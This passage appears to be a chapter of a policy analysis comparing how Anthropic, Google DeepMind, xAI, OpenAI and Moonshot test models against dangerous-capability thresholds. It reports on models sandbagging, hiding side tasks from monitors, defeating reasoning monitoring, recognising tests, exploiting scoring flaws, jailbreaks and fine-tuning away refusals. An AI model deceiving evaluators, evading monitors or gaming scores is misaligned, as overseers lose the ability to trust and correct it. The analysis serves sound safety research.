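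The new deployment safeguards centered on classifiers that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks because, it said, building such a weapon involves long processes and repeated questions. It was not trying to stop someone from getting a single commonly available fact, such as the formula for sarin.

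Before the launch, Anthropic paid outside researchers for jailbreaks that got past the classifiers, but they tested the classifiers on Sonnet 3.7. The program moved to Opus 4 only after the launch. This was a fair test of the classifiers but a less direct test of the whole deployed system, because the underlying model also affects which requests are refused and how useful a jailbroken answer is. The bounty and other testing turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes for them.

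The system card also compares Opus 4 with and without the ASL-3 safeguards on tens of thousands of plainly harmful single requests. The share of harmless responses was 98.43% without the safeguards and 98.76% with them, a difference within the margin of error. One would expect a small change from filters with such a narrow target. When Anthropic reran the biology requests with the safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response. But these were simple prompts, not jailbreaks, so the biology result doesn't show how often the safeguards would fail against a determined attacker.

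Anthropic could exempt vetted organizations from certain classifier actions, with monitoring, and could switch the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse. As described, the exemption applied only to the classifiers, not to the model's training, so these customers presumably still received the safety-trained model rather than the helpful-only one.

### How the scores are combined

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, ASL-3 protections were already in place, and the harder question about weapons was whether the model had reached CBRN-4. Anthropic again tested several helpful-only snapshots, several safety-trained ones and the final release candidate. Some did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy, so Anthropic took the scores of all the snapshots into account in its final assessment. For many dangerous-capability tests, the system card reports the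 highest score that any snapshot achieved.

Here is the method with invented scores.

| Snapshot | Virology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 68 | 41 |
| Late safety-trained | 22 | 57 |
| Release candidate | 20 | 54 |
| Highest score | 68 | 57 |

Testing only the release candidate would have missed most of the virology ability, presumably because of refusals, and testing only the helpful-only model would have understated hacking ability by 16 points. No single snapshot scored both the 68 and the 57 in the bottom row. The combination is still a reasonable concern, because all three snapshots come from the same training run and an attacker with the weights might be able to recover both abilities in one copy.

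The highest of several scores is likely to be inflated by luck. If three snapshots are equally able and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the three scores will be about 4 points too high on average. The excess grows with more snapshots. Overestimating a dangerous capability is safer than underestimating it, but the results of a company that tests ten snapshots aren't quite comparable with those of a company that tests two.

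The highest score does not automatically settle the matter either. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, considered the release candidates, the trend during training and the views of outside experts, and judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed CBRN-4. In a trial with experts, it was slightly less helpful than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and it still made errors that would have caused a protocol to fail. Even so, Anthropic said the conclusion was less clear than it would like, partly because it had limited information about the states and groups concerned.

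### Whether a helpful-only model shows the worst case

The case for testing helpful-only models is strongest where refusals are common. On three weapons-related tasks, later safety-trained snapshots of Opus 4.6 scored poorly because they refused, while the helpful-only snapshot, which did not refuse, scored highly. Testing only the finished model would have made the ability appear to have declined during training. The system card for Claude Opus 5, a later 2026 model, reports a more reassuring helpful-only result. Anthropic found that the fully trained model refused to run a harmful influence campaign, which by itself is not evidence about its ability, and that the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run one autonomously.

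Some models from other companies are counterexamples. The helpful-only versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-6 Astra each scored below their safety-trained counterparts on at least one test, and some of Meta's supposedly unguarded Llama models still refused requests.

These gaps show that a model without refusals can still perform below its full ability, though none is large enough to discredit the method and some may be noise. A company may make its helpful-only version from an earlier checkpoint, or give it less of the training that improves coding and tool use.

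Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is a harder problem. A model that can tell it is being tested for a dangerous ability might do this to avoid the scrutiny or safeguards that a high score would bring. Helpful-only training removes the usual reason for withholding an answer, but a model that had learned to hide its abilities might keep hiding them.

One way Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 was to review 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from its dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only model. If Anthropic had run a test on a helpful-only model, it sampled only that model's transcripts for that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness, or signs that the model was considering any of these. A researcher then read the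 grader's comments on every transcript that scored above zero for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for anything concerning. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

This check works only if a sandbagging model reveals the sandbagging in what it writes. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that developers can rely on models continuing to do so, and expects them to stop when it matters most. Another test in the same system card gives some support to that worry. Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. This is evidence that the newer model can more often pursue a task without writing about it, but not that it sandbags, since the models were told to be secretive.

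Anthropic's second check compared scores from different snapshots of the model during training, so it did not rely on the model's reasoning. If a model began to sandbag partway through training, its scores on some tasks should fall. Anthropic looked for tasks on which an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile attempt scored higher than a later snapshot's 70th-percentile attempt. Eight of about 200 tasks met this condition.

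Three of the eight tasks were the weapons-related ones with refusals. Two were AI research tasks on which every snapshot did well and models tended to exploit flaws in the scoring. Anthropic attributed the drop on a hacking task to a quirk in how the model behaved in shorter contexts, since the drop disappeared with a longer one. On the other two tasks, both weapons-related, later snapshots did worse even though they hardly ever refused. Anthropic did not clearly understand why, though a brief investigation suggested harmless causes.

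Two unexplained drops in 200 tasks are not alarming, but the check can detect only a drop in scores. The curve would look normal if a model kept its scores level while its real ability rose, or if it had been sandbagging since the first snapshot tested.

Taking the best score across versions works well against refusals and the side effects of any one training run, because one willing and competent snapshot is enough to reveal an ability. It helps with sandbagging only if at least one snapshot doesn't sandbag, and it can't correct for a weakness in how the company tested every snapshot. On one AI research task, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one, and no choice of snapshot would have revealed that gap. Anthropic also acknowledged using Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that evaluated it, but didn't consider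 this a significant risk for that model.

There is also no guarantee that any snapshot has been trained to be as dangerous as possible. Section 3.2 required Anthropic to consider what an attacker might gain from fine-tuning, but the minimum was only enough training to make the model cooperative. The worst-case ability could therefore be higher than the best score across snapshots indicates.

### What version 3 changed

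Anthropic replaced the policy less than three weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 results. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and the company had reached version 3.4 by July 8. The wording of the threshold for helping novices is almost unchanged, except that it now covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold for more advanced weapons now depends on whether a model can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic also redefined its automated-research threshold and added a category for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.

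The larger change is to the safeguards: earlier versions attached a required set to each threshold, but Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to specify a list of controls for future levels of capability. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about risk. For ordinary chemical and biological weapons, developers should show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the product or by stealing the weights. A single argument now covers the risks from both the deployed system and the bare model.

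Anthropic publishes its own arguments in Risk Reports every three to six months. For each threat, it must assess "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It may also argue that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If Anthropic relies heavily on that argument in deciding to go ahead when the risk across the industry is high, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

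In its *Risk Report* from August 2026, Anthropic makes its case on misaligned models in a series of numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It says in its list of limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than it believes. Doubts about sandbagging, which were a check on the test results in the Opus 4.6 card, are now one of the premises of the safety argument.

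Version 3.4 of the policy requires Risk Reports to include capability evaluations and their results, but it no longer requires Anthropic to run those evaluations on models without harmlessness training. The company has continued to do so, as the Opus 5 system card shows, and it would be hard to make a convincing argument about stolen weights without such tests. But readers can no longer check a system card against a written rule, so they have to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

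One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was a "zone of ambiguity" in its capability tests. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. A large trial in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Testing the right version of a model doesn't solve this problem, because the uncertainty is about how much a model with a given score would help someone make a weapon.

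Anthropic's other main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers went ahead, those developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Governments had been slow to act, and some of the security that the higher levels would have required was more than any single company could achieve. The policy therefore now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plan includes keeping protections at least as strong as the existing ASL-3 protections.

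In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assess the change for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, though the views are their own. They were most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, which they think makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy had let it relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also point out that Anthropic has weakened its promises about future protections, especially security against theft by states, but not any protection already in place.

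On balance their view became more positive, because they would rather a company be open about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow. They value the Risk Reports, but note that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also report an argument for the rewrite, which is that a company has an incentive not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold if crossing it triggers very costly safeguards or a pause. Version 3 reduces that incentive, but it also removes the rule in section 3.2, which had closed off one easy way to avoid the declaration, testing a model that refuses.

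Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but says it broke promises that people had relied on. In a second post under the same title, he describes the new policy as a plan of action instead of a set of commitments, because its central ideas are flexibility and a "strong argument" and Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. His description seems right for the choice of which version to test, since testing models without harmlessness training now depends on Anthropic continuing to think it's a good idea.

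Version 3.4 appears to be the latest version of the policy. The accompanying Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public but nonbinding goals, has changed since. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 Anthropic met its goal of developing an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as effective as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It compared an automated system with bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. This should improve its estimates of how often those classifiers fail, which matter more now that the decision rests on the risk that remains after mitigations.

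## Google DeepMind and xAI: thresholds before mitigations and limits on deployed behaviour

OpenAI dropped its post-mitigation score, and Anthropic dropped its written rule about which version to test. Google DeepMind's policy still covers a model both with and without its mitigations. It sets thresholds by what the model could do without them, and decides on release by the risk that remains with them in place. In August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a different kind of red line, which limits how often the finished system may misbehave.

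### Google's Critical Capability Levels

Google calls its main red lines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). In version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a CCL is a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. In the weapons category, a model reaches the level if the help it gives people with low to medium resources would add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The hacking level is similar. Google also has an exploratory level for manipulation and two levels for AI research. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not put a number on "severe".

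Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover significant but not severe harm. One TCL is for weapons and another is for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight so well that, without further mitigations, Google can't rule out that the model will significantly undermine human control.

The definition of a CCL suggests that it applies to a version without refusal training, because Google lists safety training among its mitigations. But Google doesn't require its testers to use such a version, whereas Anthropic did until February 2026. Google says it will seek to give models appropriate tools and computing power in tests, which helps testers elicit a model's abilities but doesn't prevent refusals. In Google's glossary, "model" can also mean any checkpoint or version whose basic abilities come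 mainly from the same original training run. This is sensible because otherwise every retrained copy would count as a new model, but readers have to look elsewhere to find out which copy Google tested.

One of the AI-research levels doesn't fit the pattern. A model reaches it only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates. Testing a checkpoint can't establish that, so Google has to look at what happens once its own staff use the model. Google argues that attackers may try harder than its testers to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, but that nobody is likely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. Its own experience should therefore be a fair guide to the worst case.

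### From the first test to the decision to release

Google first assesses inherent risk, meaning the risk before mitigations. It runs a full capability assessment, with tests for each kind of threat, before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions get a lighter check after each round of post-training, based on measures such as size and general benchmark scores. Google repeats the full assessment only if a version has become materially more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A version that differs only in having no filters would therefore not need a new capability assessment, which is reasonable if the testers switched the filters off the first time.

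Because models can improve between full assessments, Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a CCL corresponds to 80 points on a hacking test, that new versions gain about 3 points a month, and that Google runs a full assessment every four months. A model could gain 12 points before the next assessment, so the alert threshold should be 68. If models start gaining 6 points a month, Google should lower the threshold to 56 or assess them every two months. The framework allows for both. Real alert thresholds may draw on expert judgment instead of a single score.

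When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and writes a response plan. The plan usually centers on mitigations, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. This can be justified, for example if a test turned out to be too easy, but a company in a hurry to launch could also do it for convenience.

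The mitigations include security measures to protect the weights and deployment measures such as refusal training, monitoring, identity checks and bug bounties. For the weapons, hacking and manipulation levels, Google recommends security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends stronger security for the AI-research levels.

Google then assesses the risk that remains in the model with its mitigations in place. It tests refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, and considers how widely it plans to release the model, how often people attempt that kind of misuse, and what other companies' models already offer. If the model has reached a CCL, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risk is now acceptable.

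Google considers the risk acceptable if the model has reached none of the levels. If the model has reached a misuse level, a Google governance body must find the residual risk acceptable before an external release, but not before internal use or further development. For the AI research and stealth levels, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. Google separately requires adequate security for the weights, but it can accept weaker security than it recommends if, for example, it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

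Google doesn't set a numerical limit for residual risk, and whether it finds that risk acceptable can depend partly on its competitors. If another public model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google considers its own release likely to add little risk. A Gemini model that was unacceptable to release could therefore become acceptable, with no change to the model or its filters, because a rival had released a less protected one. This makes some sense for a single release, since an attacker would presumably use the easier model, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

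The newsletter frontierrisk's article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall, mainly because of the TCLs and the stronger security standard. But it objects that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. This seems to matter most for the acceptance decision, because an outsider could at least try to reproduce a capability test.

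Version 3.1 appears to be current. It was the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in late July 2026, and Google was still assessing models against the TCLs in October.

### Gemini 4 Argon

The earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the CCL, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google kept its mitigations active.

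Google began releasing Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. It published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers dangerous capabilities and misuse safeguards in different sections. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the summary as saying that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the CCLs for hacking and for biological weapons information, or the TCL for stealth.

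"Unmitigated" at least specifies which version the finding is about. Like OpenAI's pre-mitigation models, that version probably still had some mitigations, because Google also filtered Argon's training data.

"Approaching" is less helpful, because a model that Google says might be approaching a CCL might also have passed it. A model that approaches a CCL should trigger an alert and a response plan, while one that reaches it needs a safety case before general release. Anthropic's old policy required the stronger protections in cases of doubt, but Google has no equally clear rule. The stealth finding is even vaguer, because the TCL is itself defined by what Google can't rule out.

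Google added protections without settling the question. These include classifiers, probes that look inside the model for signs of misuse, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and enforcement against users' accounts. The safety report includes separate tests of how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests and how well they withstand jailbreaks, both for hacking and for chemical and biological harm.

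Google also planned to give different users different versions. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), trusted cyber defenders and Google's own teams were to get Argon without its hacking guardrails. Paying customers would get Argon later, after Google had strengthened the safeguards. Google's framework allows this because the governance body can accept the risk of a small, private release even when the model has reached a CCL, and it doesn't have to approve internal use for misuse risks. Google can therefore make several release decisions based on a single capability finding, each with different mitigations.

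Google followed the same order with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and published some scores relevant to defenders. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that in tests "conducted without guardrails", Carbon scored 88.2% on finding vulnerabilities in real software, 54.8% on determining whether vulnerabilities can be exploited, and 71.0% on fixing flaws. These scores are from public benchmarks, not from a determination of whether Carbon reached the CCL.

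Mowshowitz praises the length of the Argon report but found it frustrating because he often couldn't tell what a score meant, and he calls its table of thresholds sloppy and confusing. He also notes that Argon recognizes tests much more often than earlier models. This makes both Google's capability tests and its safeguard tests less reliable, since the model could deliberately underperform in the first and behave unusually well in the second. Argon can also often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although it then does worse on hard tasks. Google considers this monitoring one of its most effective techniques, so the finding is directly relevant to the residual risk.

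Google uses its own experience as the test for AI research. It found no significant acceleration of the whole process, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

### xAI's limits on answers and lies

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025, one of the twelve policies that METR compares, set numerical conditions for deploying a system. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for dangerous biological or chemical information. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to lie and compares its answer with the one it gives when asked neutrally.

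Both of xAI's limits apply to the system after safety training, with its filters on. OpenAI's 2023 limit for release also applied after mitigations, but xAI did not count refusals as a lack of ability, which is a more honest use of the same evidence.

The limits are not very demanding, however. A system that answers 4% of restricted queries passes. An attacker who rewords a question 50 times, with an independent 4% chance each time, has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a weapons project needs many answers, but rewording a question takes almost no effort. Because of sampling error, a system with a true answer rate of 8% would also pass a 100-query test about 9% of the time. A model could lie in 49% of MASK's test situations and pass, although those situations are designed to tempt it to lie, so the result is weak evidence of how often it lies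 in ordinary conversations.

A model can pass such a test and still have dangerous abilities, as Grok 4 shows. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) identifies the model's biology ability as the company's greatest concern and reports that it is significantly above the level of human experts. The card also reports strong chemistry ability, while outside testing put Grok 4 below a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. A system with this much biological knowledge can stay under the answer limit only by declining or blocking requests. xAI's mitigations included safety training and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Someone running stolen weights could leave out the system prompt.

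The choice of checkpoint matters more when the limit is on behavior. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports tests on a near-final version of Grok 4 Fast, a later model. This is usually close enough for a capability test, because a last round of training rarely adds much knowledge of virology. But that training can change what a model refuses, which is what the answer limit measures. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is better in this respect, since it gives results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it specifies otherwise. However, the outside evaluators who tested the model's refusals had an early snapshot, so the independent check did not cover the version released to users.

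In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI also describes its safeguards as "appropriate for its capability threshold". So by April 2026, xAI was at least using the term "capability threshold" alongside its measurements of behavior.

### The same two models under both rules

In an example with invented numbers, the capability rule requires strong safeguards and a risk review before release for any model that scores 60 or more on a biology test when tested without mitigations. The behavioral rule bars the launch of any system that answers 5% or more of restricted queries.

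| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology score without mitigations | 85 | 30 |
| Restricted queries answered after mitigations | 1% | 12% |
| Result under the capability rule | Safeguards and review required | Release allowed |
| Result under the behavioral rule | Release allowed | Release forbidden |

The behavioral rule is easier for outsiders to check. Anyone with an account could send the strong model a few hundred restricted queries and check the company's 1% figure, whereas measuring the capability score of 85 requires a helpful-only version that outside testers seldom get. The 1% is also much closer to what users experience. If the strong model's refusals had been badly trained and it answered 30% of the queries, the behavioral rule would stop the launch. The capability score would still be 85, because it doesn't distinguish a well-protected product from a badly protected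 one.

Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that raises the strong model's answer rate from 1% to 70%. The company's test result is then out of date, and people using the jailbreak can get expert-level biology answers. If the weights leak, thieves can train away the refusals, and the rate approaches 100%. The capability rule gives the same result before and after either event, and it would have required strong safeguards from the start. Unlike the behavioral rule, it also doesn't block the weak model for giving answers that may be no more useful than a textbook.

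A fixed behavioral limit treats every answer as equally dangerous, but an answer rate of 5% may be tolerable for a weak model and far too high for a strong one. Google's framework avoids this problem by calling for more evidence as capability rises, but it doesn't specify how low the answer rate has to be or how hard testers should try to raise it. A limit like xAI's would fit well into Google's residual risk assessment if Google measured the answer rate under serious attack and tightened the limit for more capable models. The capability threshold would still have to come first, because it determines how strict the limit should be.

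Dishonesty is harder to address with a capability threshold. A threshold based on the ability to lie would cover nearly every capable model, since nearly all can write a false sentence, but the risk depends on whether a model does lie. Google's stealth TCL partly avoids this problem by measuring whether a model could get past oversight, which not every model can do. Even then, Google may accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That judgment is about behavior, and a model that recognizes tests can behave better during them than it otherwise would.

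## Open-weight models: gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly rely on safeguards that work only while the developer runs the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer add a classifier, close an account or recall the copies. This is why Anthropic's old policy nearly ruled out publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

Outsiders can also retrain the models they download, so the released version is the wrong one to compare with a red line. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) instead measures an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. The framework is a joint proposal from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models. It would let developers assess a closed model as deployed, with refusal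 training and monitoring in place. This is more lenient than the capability thresholds OpenAI and Google apply to their own closed models.

The answer also depends on which attackers are realistic. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, ranging from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organizations with as much money and computing power as a developer. Only the better-equipped groups can retrain the largest models, but once one skilled team removes the safeguards and shares the modified model, everyone else can download it. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal from West Point, published a pilot test of how AI models handle terrorism-related requests. The test found almost no guardrails on modified open-weight models. Modifying a model may carry legal duties, but people planning an attack are unlikely to comply with them.

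### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models, in August 2025, it tried to build the kind of modified version an attacker might make. Developers of earlier open models had often reported only how frequently the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead studied how dangerous someone could deliberately make gpt-oss.

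They imagined an attacker who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch but had technical experts, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They then took on that role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. After one round of training, the model refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general ability. They trained further to try to make one copy as good as possible at biology, with the help of a web browser, and another at hacking. All the tests used a near-final checkpoint of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

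The main comparison model was OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High threshold. The researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary product for hacking, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. They also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Retraining made the most difference on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version passed the human expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained version still fell short of the expert baseline of 54% on finding errors in laboratory protocols, although OpenAI had built extra training data to address that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge but did worse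 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with a browser.

The gains in hacking were much smaller. After practice on 264 competition puzzles, the model improved slightly on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Several other methods of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points.

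Giving the model more attempts could help, though. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many failures would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws could keep trying despite them.

OpenAI argued that o3 was below High and the retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3 on average, so gpt-oss was below High too. The argument is stronger for hacking, where Wallace and colleagues put every model they tested well below the threshold, than for biology. OpenAI had decided a month earlier to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution, so o3 may have been close to the threshold there. The paper left the final rating to OpenAI's wider review but said its findings had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

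The paper thanks METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang for their feedback but doesn't record what, if anything, they disputed. It also lists several reasons the researchers might have underestimated the worst case. Their training dataset was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, their tools were basic, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

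OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned only its own model, so its comparison with other open models probably underestimated what attackers could already do with the Chinese ones and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. It did not compare gpt-oss with other open models on hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later found that gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 35.5% for DeepSeek R1-0528, one of the models OpenAI had used as a baseline for biology. The paper's reassurance about hacking therefore depends on gpt-oss being weak in absolute terms.

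### Open models since gpt-oss

These findings describe the attackers and tools of August 2025. The gpt-oss weights haven't changed, but someone who retrains them now has better software, better training data and stronger models to learn from. Attackers also have less reason to retrain gpt-oss, since much more capable open models are available.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking operations. Closed models began solving some of its tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so that summer.

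The British and American governments tested K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The network had no active defenders and wasn't one of those OpenAI had used, but completing the attack even once is far better than gpt-oss's failures a year earlier.

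K3 was weaker at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and never reached the last stage, running code of the attacker's choice. The best models reached that stage on about half the flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' outside safeguards to measure their full ability. They didn't need to do much of this for K3, which attempted every hacking task despite its own safeguards. K3's safety-trained version therefore differed little from a helpful-only one for hacking.

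### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its own servers on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the license lets users modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model.

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the announcement's section on hacking. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as post-training continued. It traced the increase to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning. For the open release, it removed the security-related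 data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared a version trained without these cuts with the one it planned to release. Its internal test, xdev-bench-hard, uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version 81.0%. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the original K3 scored 33.3%. The table adds rival models' results and ExploitBench scores from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights.

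| Model | Weights public? | Moonshot's test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 33.3% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | Yes | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Yes | 85.7% | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | No | 90.5% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | not given | 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | not given | 100% |

(The ExploitBench score for K3 comes from the two governments' test, so its conditions may differ from those behind the other scores in that column.)

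Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability only relative to a version that nobody outside the company has. Anyone who switches from K3 to K3.1 Pro still gets a model that is much better at hacking. Without the reduction, the score would have risen by about 57 points. The reduction removed 9.5 of those points, or roughly a sixth.

Even that effect is less certain than the decimal scores make it look. The five scores on Moonshot's test are consistent with solving 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 of 21 tasks. If the test does have 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer without the security data, and two training runs could easily differ by that much by chance. The increase from 7 tasks for K3 to 17 for K3.1 Pro is much harder to attribute to chance.

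No government or independent laboratory appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, from either before or after November 4. The closest outside reference is the July test of K3. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the top American models averaged 76.2% at that time. K3.1 Pro's 74.7% on ExploitBench would put it roughly level with them three months later, even after the cuts. *Closing in on Mythos 5* (Colville) likewise puts K3.1 Pro only a few points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark.

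Moonshot deserves credit for publishing scores with and without the cuts, which few developers do. But Moonshot made both versions itself, and Tse and colleagues' proposed framework calls for a third score, from a copy that a capable outsider has retrained to be good at hacking. Moonshot doesn't seem to have published one. The 90.5% is a reasonable first guess at what such a copy would score, but the copy could score higher, because Moonshot wasn't trying to maximize the score.

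The model's size does limit who could make that copy. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even a heavily compressed version takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so it won't run on an ordinary home computer. This stops many casual attackers from running it themselves, but not a criminal group that can rent servers.

Moonshot also had reasons to make the cuts that had little to do with a red line. China's government had proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship private. It's hard to tell how much of the restraint would last if the proposal failed.

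### Missing knowledge as a mitigation or a lower capability

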